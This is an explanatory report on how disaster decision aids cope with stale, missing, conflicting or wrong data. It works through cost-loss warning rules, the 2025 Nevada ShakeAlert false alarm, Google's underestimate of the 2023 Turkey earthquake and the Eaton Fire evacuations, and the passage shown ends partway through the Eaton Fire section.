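# How AI systems should act under degraded information during disaster response

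## What disaster responders need to know, and how their information degrades

Fire services, flood forecasters and emergency managers increasingly rely on software to spot hazards, predict where they will go, map the damage and summarise thousands of reports. Such software is a decision aid, meaning it detects, forecasts, summarises or recommends to inform a responder's decision, or issues a warning itself. Every decision aid needs data, but disasters tend to cut off the supply, and responders still have to decide with whatever data is left. Floods carry away river gauges, smoke grounds aircraft, and earthquakes cut the power to phone masts.

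Degraded information is data that are stale, missing, conflicting or wrong when a decision has to be made. A decision aid working from such data can give its best answer, withhold an answer, or refer the decision to a person. The right choice depends on who is deciding, how much time they have, and how much harm a mistake could do.

### Who decides, and how fast

In the United States, one person, the incident commander, runs the response at the scene. *Incident Commander Responsibilities*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the commander overall authority over operations there. The commander sets the objectives and strategy, orders and releases resources, and approves the plan of action and any information released to the media. According to FEMA, an off-site emergency operations centre supports the commander by finding resources and coordinating the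 agencies involved. When agencies compete for scarce resources, a policy group of their senior executives sets the priorities. FEMA's course manual *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025) states that this group does not command the incident.

Emergency managers mostly work behind the scenes, helping organisations prepare, work together and divide resources, while first responders do the rescuing. Researcher Jessica Jensen draws this distinction in an interview for *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND.

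Forecasters decide which warning to issue, and other people decide how to respond. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses four colours, with advice running from "no severe weather" at green through "be aware" at yellow and "be prepared" at amber to "take action" at red. A householder who reads an amber warning still has to decide, for example, whether to move the car uphill.

The time available to act ranges from seconds to days. An earthquake alert has seconds to reach people before the strong shaking does, so no human can review it, and the warning system follows rules its designers set long before. An evacuation allows minutes to hours, and a commander with a fire two ridges away might have time for one phone call. The commander may also have to recommend the evacuation to a sheriff or an elected official, because local law determines who can order it. Flood preparation and damage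 surveys run over days, so a damage analyst who doubts a satellite image can ask for another one the next day. The FEMA manual allows for a similar range, with action plans that cover anywhere from an hour to several days.

### Four ways for information to degrade

| Kind | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The data were correct when recorded but may no longer describe the situation | A fire perimeter mapped at noon is still on the screen at six |
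| Missing | The data never arrived | A river gauge stops transmitting as the water reaches it |
| Conflicting | Two sources cannot both be right | A satellite map shows a bridge standing, and a caller reports that it has fallen |
| Wrong | The data did not match the world even when recorded | A faulty sensor registers strong shaking where the ground is still |

Missing, stale and conflicting data differ in how easy they are to notice. Software can easily detect a missing reading, unless a programmer has set it to fill gaps with the last known value or a zero. A stale or wrong value then hides the gap. Responders can recognize stale data only if each item includes the time of observation, which may be hours before it arrived. They can find conflicts only where two sources cover the same place and a person or program compares them.

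Data can be wrong without any visible sign. The usual defence is to check one source against another, but this fails when a single fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If two maps agree because they use the same broken feed, they count as only one piece of evidence.

Another agency often has the data that responders are missing. In *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, says that fragmented information sharing is a longstanding problem in the United States, where organisations work in silos and nobody has a complete picture of an incident.

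### How sure is sure enough

Degraded information usually leaves responders less sure rather than completely uninformed, and a decision aid can express that uncertainty as a probability. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. For example, events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time.

Raw model output often gives unreliable probabilities. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) examined a Met Office tool that suggests warnings to forecasters. The tool used 51 runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions, and treated the share of runs with heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. In one example from the county of Devon, none of the runs produced more than 25 mm in the period, so the tool gave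 such rain a probability of zero, although no forecaster would consider it impossible. The researchers found that the raw forecasts were unreliable and that warnings based on them led to higher losses.

Calibration is not enough, though. In the 324 twelve-hour periods that Economou and colleagues used to fit their models, more than 30 mm of rain fell about 5% of the time. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance of that much rain for every period that winter would have been calibrated but no help on any particular day. A well-built decision aid that loses all its inputs is in about the same position, because it can report only the long-run frequency.

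What should a commander do with a 5% chance? The standard answer is the cost-loss rule. Suppose that a protective action costs C, and that it would prevent a loss of L if the hazard came. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when

p > C/L.

If an evacuation order causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a possible loss of 20, the commander should give it once the probability of the larger loss passes 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, the expected loss from staying put is 2 units, compared with 1 for evacuating. At 3%, it is only 0.6, so the order is not worth giving.

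Even when the rule works as intended, nineteen in twenty orders given right at the threshold will be false alarms, meaning warnings of a hazard that does not arrive. The opposite error is a miss, a hazard that arrives with no warning or with one too weak or too late to act on. When a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, a sensible policy produces many false alarms.

The rule also shows why calibration matters. If a decision aid gives 3% when the true figure is 10%, a commander who follows it will wait, and on average will lose twice as much as one who gives the order.

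Losing data can by itself change the answer. Suppose that with every camera working, a well-calibrated system puts the chance of fire reaching a town at 1%. The cameras then fail, and the best estimate from the remaining data is 6%. The rule now favours an evacuation order, although nobody has seen any more fire than before. Commanders at the Eaton Fire in California in January 2025 had to make evacuation decisions without being able to see the fire, and a lack of images in such a case is not evidence of safety.

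### The price of waiting

The simple rule assumes one chance to decide. Responders usually get several, and waiting for the next update is the most natural response to bad data. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr account for this by replacing the choice "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait". In their model, a hurricane may be heading for a coastal site, and responders decide what to do every six hours, when a new forecast arrives. Once they choose to protect the site, they have no further decisions to make. Waiting brings new information, but preparation costs more the later it starts. Regnier and Harr find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision point, using the best choice at each point to determine the best choice at the one before it. One of the resulting rules is to prepare if C is less than p × L minus the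 value of waiting.

Suppose a fire has an 8% chance of reaching a town, where it would cause a loss of 20 units. An evacuation order issued now costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss. In an hour the roads will be busier, so an order will cost 2 units and prevent only half the loss.

Waiting is just about defensible if a working camera will settle the question within the hour. There is a 92% chance that the commander never needs the order and an 8% chance of losing 2 on the order and another 10 anyway, for an average loss of 0.96, compared with 1 for ordering now. If the camera is down and nothing new will arrive, the order should go out now, because the commander will know no more in an hour. By then the better option would be to do nothing, at an average loss of 1.6.

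Waiting is useful only for the information it would bring. Waiting for better data is a decision with downsides like any other, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has to sign an order to wait.

### Whose losses, and how rare a disaster

Setting C and L means putting evacuation traffic and human lives on one scale, which strikes many people as arbitrary or worse. Economou and colleagues accept that working out the losses is the hardest part of building a warning system, but argue that an agency is in a weak position if it cannot state its losses and let outsiders criticise them. Any warning threshold implies some trade-off between false alarms and misses, even if nobody has written it down. By their account, many operational systems had no written statement of this trade-off, including the Met Office's severe weather warnings and the UK Environment Agency's flood warnings.

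The trade-off also depends on what each person stands to lose. Forecasters fear that too many false alarms will lose them the public's trust, while householders fear losing their homes. Economou and colleagues built a warning rule around the losses of a generic member of the public. It issued more high-level warnings than the Met Office tool, which they suggest may not suit risk-averse people.

The rule also minimises the average loss, but an agency may care more about its worst month. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) worked through a hazard that strikes about one day in thirty, with decent but imperfect forecasts. Protection costs a tenth as much as being caught unprepared. The average monthly loss is lowest when the system warns on 8% of the days when the hazard doesn't strike, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest when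 it warns on 23% of them.

On the performance curve that Stephenson assumed, moving from the first setting to the second raises the share of events caught from about 47% to about 75%, and raises false alarms from about two a month to nearly seven. The average loss rises from roughly 0.81 to 0.99, compared with 1 for never warning at all, so protecting against the bad month gives up nearly all of the forecasts' average benefit. That may still be worthwhile for a town that could not survive the bad month. The two settings move further apart as the hazard gets rarer. Stephenson treats each day as independent, but real hazards cluster, which makes the totals more variable and extreme losses more of a concern.

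### Declining to answer

A decision aid does not have to answer every question. It can abstain, which means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes over the question. It can also defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. A damage-mapping program abstains when it leaves a city block unlabelled because cloud covers it, and it also defers if it sends the block to an analyst.

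A decision aid that flags a question for a person is designed to defer, but if nobody is watching the screen, it has in practice abstained. Either way, time keeps passing. While an evacuation question sits in someone's queue, the town's residents stay where they are, just as if the answer had been no. Where time may run out, responders therefore need a fallback rule, which is an action agreed in advance for when neither the decision aid nor a person can decide in time. For an automatic earthquake alert, that action might be to stay silent or to issue a warning. Cost-loss arithmetic is a reasonable way to choose, and people can do it calmly beforehand.

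### What is on the market

The most complete survey of the available software is *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in August. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers searched conference exhibitor lists, company databases and the web, partly with large language models, and took recommendations from experts. They reduced 1,892 candidates to 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies, all headquartered in the United States. One language model gathered the details of each product, and a second, from a different provider, checked them. Seven analysts then reviewed a random sample of 240 products by hand.

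More products serve response (53%) than recovery (36%) or preparedness (12%). The largest group, 516 products, helps responders monitor hazards and share a picture of what is happening. Degraded information damages this work most directly.

About 78% of the products need a continuous internet connection and stop working without one. Another 11% tolerate interruptions, and 10% work fully offline. For most of the market, then, a network failure disables the decision aid as well as cutting off its data, so its ability to handle poor inputs no longer matters. Most cloud products can fail even when the local network works, because they also depend on the company's servers, which a regional disaster may overload or knock out. Jensen and colleagues found that 44% of products need a steady supply of data from the customer, such as staff entries or camera feeds, and they doubt that this burden eases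 when the product is most needed. About 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

These figures deserve some caution because the connectivity shares cover all 1,179 products, not just those for response, and the researchers sometimes inferred a product's connectivity from its documentation. Almost everything in the survey comes from public information, much of it written by the companies. The analysts' hand check used the same web pages that the software had found, so it shows that the entries fairly reflect those pages, but not that the pages are accurate.

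Most importantly, the survey did not measure performance. Nearly three-quarters of the products are in use at several sites or in several countries, but Jensen and colleagues warn that deployment is not evidence that a product performs well. The most widely deployed products include general office software whose customers may never have managed a disaster. Sales demonstrations provide little further evidence because, as Flynn-Nevins told Daftari, they often rely on "controlled scenarios and clean data".

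## Two earthquake alert failures: Nevada in 2025 and Turkey in 2023

On 4 December 2025, phones across northern California sounded an alarm for an earthquake in Nevada that never happened. On 6 February 2023, a different system underestimated a huge earthquake in southern Turkey so badly that it sent only 469 of its loudest warnings. In both cases, software acted on a few seconds of data that no person had checked, because earthquake alerts must go out too quickly for human review.

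### How an alert outruns an earthquake

Nobody can predict earthquakes. Mostafa Mousavi, a Harvard researcher who also works on Google's alerts, explains in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that early warning begins only once an earthquake is under way. An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at roughly 6 km a second and usually do little damage. S-waves shake the ground harder but travel at only about 3.5 km a second, so a message on a data network can easily overtake them.

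ShakeAlert, the public warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, works in four steps:

1. The first P-waves reach the nearest seismometers, and software registers a trigger wherever the motion jumps well above its usual background level.
2. A processing centre compares the times and places of the triggers. If they fit waves spreading from a single point, the software groups them into one event.
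3. The software estimates the event's magnitude from the first few seconds of motion, then predicts how hard the ground will shake in each area.
4. If the estimates pass fixed thresholds, the system sends a message to phone networks and apps, which alert people in the affected area.

Alert thresholds differ by channel. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake phone app gives a warning at magnitude 4.5 or above if at least "weak" shaking is expected at the user's location. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without any app, require at least magnitude 5.0 and "light" shaking.

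A real earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024 shows how little time there is to send a warning. According to the automatic summary of that event (ShakeAlert, 2024), the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, when the shaking had already spread 58 km. The shaking was about 2 seconds from Carson City, 63 km from the epicentre, and about 8 seconds from South Lake Tahoe, at 85 km, and the message still had to reach people's phones. No scientist could have reviewed the data in that time, so people on duty can only withdraw a bad alert after it has gone out.

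Very little of this is machine learning. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, combines three algorithms: EPIC, FinDer and GFAST (USGS, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, 2026). EPIC works mainly from P-waves, so it is very sensitive and usually a little faster than other methods, according to the Southern California Seismic Network. FinDer compares the pattern of shaking with templates for faults of different lengths, and GFAST uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. All three are conventional algorithms that use rules engineers wrote and formulas they fitted to past earthquakes.

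Google's phone-based system relies on similar methods. Its servers compare signals from phones with a physical model of how seismic waves spread, according to the journalist John Timmer. Machine learning has a larger part in the research behind MyShake, which *Earthquake Detection in a Static and Dynamic Environment* describes as combining a seismic method with machine learning to detect earthquakes on volunteers' phones. The app's public alerts in California, though, come from ShakeAlert. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists the Nevada false alarm and calls ShakeAlert an AI system, which is a broad use of the term. The label matters little to the problem of degraded information, because a neural network using the same broken link would have received the same false readings.

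### The earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert issued its message at 8:07 a.m. Pacific time. The automatic summary, ShakeAlert (2025), records a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 km east of Carson City, based on data from five stations. It predicted that S-waves would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds and South Lake Tahoe in about 15. Phones as far away as San Francisco received instructions to drop, cover and hold on, and at least one television station reported the earthquake.

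Scientists soon withdrew the alert. In KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, called it the system's first "through and through" false alert. ShakeAlert had previously warned too many people about real earthquakes, but it had never warned the public about a nonexistent one. MyShake's operators had counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

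The first explanations came within days. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the station had created problems with data transmission, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data but did not.

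*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, January 2026) gives a fuller account. Three of the five stations gave false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's data processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a city, picked up local noise, which urban stations often do, though the noise is rarely strong enough to matter. USGS acknowledged that ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals had been insufficient, and described its analysis as preliminary.

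Five members of Congress had already asked the agency why several stations would report shaking when there was none (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). Requiring several stations to agree is the system's main defence against a bad sensor. ShakeAlert's chief scientist explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* that the system needs at least four stations, and on 4 December it had five.

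### Why the agreement misled

Agreement between stations is strong evidence only if they fail separately. Suppose that each station gives a false reading in 1 out of every 1,000 ten-second windows. These are assumed numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the faults are independent, all five stations are wrong in the same window with probability

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵.

Now suppose that three of the stations share a communications link, which also fails in 1 window out of 1,000 and makes all three wrong when it does. Only three things now have to go wrong together: the link, the fourth station and the fifth. The probability is

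(1/1,000)³ = 10⁻⁹,

which is a million times higher. The shared link is a common-cause failure, and a program that counts stations without knowing how they are connected will be far too confident.

How much this matters depends on how often real earthquakes happen. Suppose one large enough to trigger all five stations starts nearby about once every 30 years, or in roughly 1 of every 100 million windows.

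| Situation | Chance of five false readings in a window | False events compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| All five stations fail independently | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 false for every 10 million real |
| Three stations share one link | 10⁻⁹ | 1 false for every 10 real |
| Three stations share one link, which is already broken | 10⁻⁶ | 100 false for every 1 real |

In the second row, an alert is still right about 91% of the time. Under the cost-loss rule the system should send it, because spending a few seconds under a table is a small inconvenience compared with the harm a collapsing ceiling can do. In the third row, the same five readings are almost certainly false. The system can distinguish these two situations by checking whether the link is working, but not from the readings alone.

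A simple remedy would be to count all the stations that depend on the same link as one. The five stations in Nevada would then have counted as three, one short of the required four, and no alert would have gone to phones. But real earthquakes also happen in remote places where many stations share a link. There, the system would take longer to get four independent triggers, and people close to the epicentre might get no warning.

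A lack of detections at neighbouring stations can also be evidence that an event is false. In the real earthquake of December 2024, ShakeAlert's final message, 36.5 seconds after the start, used 31 stations. The false event stayed at five stations and magnitude 5.9 from first message to last. A real earthquake of that size would soon have set off many more stations, so software could have treated the lack of further detections as a sign that the event might be false. But it would have had to wait to see whether more stations detected the event. A three-second wait in December 2024 would have used up all of Carson City's 2 seconds of warning and more than a third of South Lake Tahoe's 8.

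### What USGS has changed

Operators first removed the suspect data by temporarily disconnecting some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert while they investigated, Graff reported. This prevented a repeat but left the system with fewer sensors in a region where real earthquakes occur.

In its January statement, USGS promised changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers. It said it was working to integrate them while keeping detection extremely fast, but gave no technical details or date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new safeguards address shared links or only odd-looking signals. A filter for odd signals might prevent a repeat of 4 December but miss the next failure in a shared link, which could produce quite different signals.

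In one night in March 2026, the agency's automated detection system listed several more non-existent earthquakes in northern and central California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026). No phones sounded an alarm, but this is little evidence that the safeguards worked, because even a real earthquake of magnitude 3.8 is too small to trigger a phone alert.

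ShakeAlert has also worked in real earthquakes since then. More than a million people received alerts when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026 (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026). USGS and the Nevada Seismological Laboratory now plan to extend public alerts to Nevada and will ask Congress for money in the 2028 fiscal year (University of Nevada, Reno, *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada*, 2026). Any new stations would protect against another false alarm only to the extent that they do not depend on the same few links.

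### A magnitude 7.8 earthquake taken for a minor one

Few countries can afford a dense network of seismometers, so Google uses phones instead. *Android Earthquake Alerts*, by the Google engineer Marc Stogaitis (2025), describes how this works. A phone lying still can detect a P-wave with its accelerometer, the sensor also used to rotate the screen. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers, which compare signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and alert people farther from it.

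In 2023 the system had two alert levels. "Be Aware" was for light shaking and did not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. "Take Action" was for stronger shaking. It took over the screen and made a loud noise regardless of the phone's settings. The first earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when only a Take Action alert would have woken most people.

The 2023 earthquake in Turkey had a magnitude of 7.8, but Google's system estimated it at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole number on the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy as the one before, so even the higher estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shakes the ground hard only near its epicentre, if at all. The software detected the earthquake, but with so low an estimate, hardly anyone appeared to need the loud alarm.

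About 10 million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have had up to 35 seconds' warning, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake.

| | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
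|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as it happened | 469 | About 500,000 |
| Second earthquake, as it happened | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, simulated with the revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

These figures come from *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, which Google researchers and their colleagues published in *Science* in July 2025. The researchers attributed the failure to "limitations to the detection algorithms".

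Part of the difficulty affects every early warning system. A rupture spreads along a fault, which can take a minute or more in a very large earthquake, so the first few seconds may look much like the start of a smaller event. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, ShakeAlert, which uses conventional seismometers, first estimated its magnitude at 5.6, 15 seconds after it began. Although that earthquake began offshore, with few stations nearby, the estimate was too low by 1.4, a smaller error than in Turkey, where Google had phones all around and its estimates were too low by about 3.

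Another phone network, Earthquake Network, did better in the same earthquake. People choose to install its app, which monitors shaking while a phone is charging. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the app gave users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking. Ordinary phones had therefore picked up enough information early enough for a useful alert, and the weak point was how Google's software used that information.

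The simulation is a replay test, in which a system runs on recorded data from a past disaster. It shows that the revised algorithm handles this earthquake, but Google's researchers already knew the earthquake's size when they revised it. An algorithm tuned to catch one enormous earthquake might still underestimate the next, or overestimate moderate ones and wake millions of people unnecessarily. Better evidence has to come from earthquakes that happened after the revision.

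### More than two years to an explanation

In 2023, long before Google explained the failure, a BBC team visited three cities in the earthquake zone, spoke to hundreds of people and found nobody who had received a warning. Google said at the time that its alert had gone to millions of people before the first earthquake, and that the system had "performed well". The figures in *Science* do not support this. At most about half a million people had received any alert before the first earthquake's shaking, and nearly all of those alerts were at the level that would not have woken a sleeping person.

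The paper appeared 29 months after the earthquakes. Elizabeth Reddy, an assistant professor at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC that she was "really frustrated that it took so long", given that people had died. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, said it was critical to be very transparent about how well such a system works. He worried that governments might decide not to build their own warning systems because Google already had one.

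Google replied that every early warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large earthquakes, and that its alerts supplement national systems rather than replace them. The first point is true, as the Cape Mendocino estimate shows, but it explains the error and not the delay. The second is reasonable for a country with a national system, but many of the places Google covers don't have one.

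Because of the delay, emergency planners in the 98 countries where Google's alerts were active by the end of 2023 had no published figures on how the system had handled its largest earthquake. USGS took 40 days to publish a station-by-station account of the faults behind the Nevada alert. A false alarm is easier to explain than a missed one, but also harder to hide, because millions of people notice when no earthquake comes. People who should have received an alarm and didn't may never find out.

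### Google's record since 2023

According to Stogaitis, the median error of Google's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, making it about as accurate as traditional networks. But the median is a poor guide to the worst cases, because very large earthquakes are so rare that the system could get every one of them wrong and barely change the figure.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a good test of Android's alerts in moderately strong shaking. Google researchers Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, though people near the source had less. The researchers put true positives at 90% and precision at 99%, meaning very few alerts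 were unnecessary.

Venezuela provided the harder test on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck in quick succession. The country has no national warning system. Google's alerts gave 11.4 million people between a few seconds and two minutes of warning, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026). Google says phones picked up the first waves 3 seconds after the earthquake began, and that the system confirmed it and started sending alerts 6 seconds later, as reported in The Yeshiva World's *How Google’s Android Earthquake Alert System Warned Millions Before Venezuela’s Deadly Quake* (2026).

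More than 2,000 people died, and Harvard FAS estimates that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred. Mousavi told Harvard EPS that hundreds of videos, some with the alarm audible 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking, were among the most robust evidence that the system had worked. The videos show that alerts arrived in time for many people, but not how many people received none, because a missing alert leaves nothing to film. Interviews across the affected cities, like the BBC's in Turkey, would be a better check.

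The system may still underestimate large earthquakes. Screenshots in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an alert with an estimated magnitude of 6.2, a full unit below the smaller of the two earthquakes. This may have been an early estimate that later rose. An error of one unit is far less serious than an error of three, because a magnitude 6.2 earthquake is strong enough to justify loud alarms over a wide area. Still, the total of 11.4 million alerts does not show how many were loud, which was the crucial distinction in Turkey.

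In October 2026 Google announced that it was expanding the system from 98 to more than 200 regions, so Tobin's worry now applies to more governments than it did when he raised it. Google now describes three alert levels, with "Be Ready" between the original two, according to Slashdot's *Google Updates Android Earthquake Alerts With 200+ Regions* (2026).

### Confirmation costs time

Stricter confirmation would have prevented the Nevada alert, but requiring it before a top-level alarm would have made the failure in Turkey worse. If Google raises its magnitude estimates to avoid repeating that failure, it risks sending large alarms for moderate earthquakes.

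More sensors do not remove the conflict. Google's system takes signals from far more phones than ShakeAlert has seismometers, but it has still issued false alerts when something other than an earthquake shook many phones at once. Of the 1,279 events for which it issued alerts up to March 2024, three were false, according to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025). Two were thunderstorms, when heavy thunder shook phones over a wide area. The third was caused by a different alert system, whose message made many phones vibrate at the same time.

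Google responded to the thunderstorms by modelling sound better rather than requiring more phones. Sound travels through air at about a third of a kilometre per second, while seismic waves travel several kilometres per second, so the pattern of arrival times can help distinguish thunder from an earthquake. Such checks are attractive because they use data the system already has and need not delay a real alert by much. Checking whether a communications link is working has similar advantages.

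Sending alerts in stages also helps. Google's system estimates an earthquake's magnitude several times as data arrive. The first estimate gives the longest warning, and the largest reaches the most people, so a modest early alert can be followed by a more serious one. This works well for people 150 km away, who have time for a second alert, but people close to the epicentre must rely on the first estimate or get no warning. Staging also depends on the estimate rising as the earthquake grows, and in Turkey it did not rise nearly enough.

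### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

If false alarms only frighten people and send them under a table for a few seconds, warning systems should accept many of them. California's system already tends to alert generously. In June 2026, people in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord received alerts for the distant Mendocino earthquake and felt very little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that this was by design, because the threshold for delivering an alert is "weak" shaking. The main objection to generous alerting is that people may stop responding, which would make every later alert less useful.

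More than 1.5 million people answered Google's own survey, and 79% of those who received an alert but felt no shaking still called it "very helpful", Stogaitis reports. Among people who received a Take Action alert, the most common response was to drop, cover and hold on. These results are somewhat reassuring, but respondents chose to answer, and the survey didn't measure what they did at the next alert. Nearly all of Google's alerts concern real earthquakes, so those who felt nothing had probably been warned of a real one that was too weak to feel where they were. People who take cover for an earthquake that never happened may be less forgiving.

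The best evidence on behaviour comes from tornadoes, and it is divided. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm records and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Residents also had little idea what the rate was.

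The first study measures harm directly, but the link to distrust is inferred. The second relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which they may remember as better than it was. Neither study's findings apply neatly to earthquakes. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, whereas ShakeAlert had sent one wholly false alert and more than 170 real ones. It would have to send many more false alerts like the one in Nevada to reach the conditions in which Simmons and Sutter found extra deaths.

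Phone alerts carry a risk that tornado sirens do not, because users can switch them off. Someone who ignores one siren will still hear the next, but an Android user annoyed by a false alarm can disable earthquake alerts and miss every later one, including a warning of a dangerous earthquake. Google had reason to worry about this in February 2025, when it apologised for a false alarm in Brazil, as The Star's *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026) reports. The number of people who turn alerts off in the weeks after a false alarm would measure lost trust better than any survey, and the companies that run the phones are well placed to count them.

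## The Eaton Fire of January 2025: ordering evacuations without seeing the fire

The Eaton Fire burned into Altadena, California, on the night of 7 January 2025. People made the evacuation decisions, and no AI system is known to have contributed to the deaths. Officials had hours to act, compared with seconds for an earthquake alert, but for most of that time they could not see where the fire was. Investigators have since reconstructed the night in detail, so the case shows what information a wildfire decision aid would have had.

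The fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures, according to Hey SoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026). Altadena lies at the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains, and Lake Avenue divides it into east and west. The first evacuation orders went out at 7:26 p.m. for the east and eight hours later, at 3:25 a.m., for the west. LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials* notes that all but one of the deaths happened in the west.

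### What happened, hour by hour

The times below come from the May 2026 *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts*, which the consulting firm Citygate Associates wrote for the county fire department.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts in Eaton Canyon, in the mountains north-east of the town |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds halt firefighting flights |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, for zones east of Lake Avenue |
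| 9:08–9:52 p.m. | The fire moves a long way west across the mountainside, out of commanders' sight |
| 11:20 p.m. | The wind at Rubio Canyon, above Altadena, starts to swing into line with the canyon |
| 11:49 p.m. | A battalion chief reports a structure fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear that the fire is moving west and start choosing zones to evacuate |
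| 3:25 a.m. | First evacuation orders for zones west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is about a block west of Lake Avenue |

In the last report from the air, at 6:54 p.m., the helicopter coordinator told commanders that the fire was pushing strongly east. He had returned to base by 7:18. His report was correct, and ground crews' reports matched it for hours. Houses were burning in Kinneloa Mesa by 8:40 and in Sierra Madre, farther east, before 11:00. Commanders also remembered the Kinneloa Fire of 1993, which began with a heavy push east in the same mountains. They believed that the evacuation orders, which extended to Lake Avenue, left a wide buffer on the western side.

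Around midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, came to the command post and warned of a catastrophe if any of four buildings at the laboratory caught fire. Citygate found that this warning took up much of the commanders' attention for about two hours. The laboratory is on the far side of west Altadena from Eaton Canyon, where the fire started. To reach it, the fire would have had to burn through west Altadena or along the slopes just above it. Yet the commanders treated the laboratory as possibly at risk while the neighbourhoods on the way to it had no evacuation warning. Software that compared the list of threatened sites with the map of alerts could have detected this inconsistency without knowing where the fire was.

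At 2:18 a.m. a chief officer at the command post overheard radio traffic about fire running both east and west in the mountains, and immediately recognised that the west needed evacuation orders. The chief chose the zones with a representative of the county's emergency management office, who relayed the zones to colleagues at the emergency operations centre at about 3:00. The colleagues sent the orders at 3:25, 67 minutes after the radio traffic.

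Residents of two western zones waited even longer, receiving no evacuation order until 5:43 a.m., according to county records cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). By then the fire front had crossed the avenue.

### Why each source of information failed

Fire agencies learn how a new fire is behaving mostly from the aircraft they send to fight it. When wind grounded those aircraft during the Eaton Fire, commanders had five other possible sources of information.

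The first was a fire-spread model. A specialist enters the weather, the slope, and the type and density of the vegetation, and the software predicts how the fire will advance. Citygate gives two reasons why a model would not have helped. It needs regular observations of the real fire to correct its predictions, and no aircraft could fly to collect them. It also works only for vegetation, so it can't predict how a fire moves from house to house.

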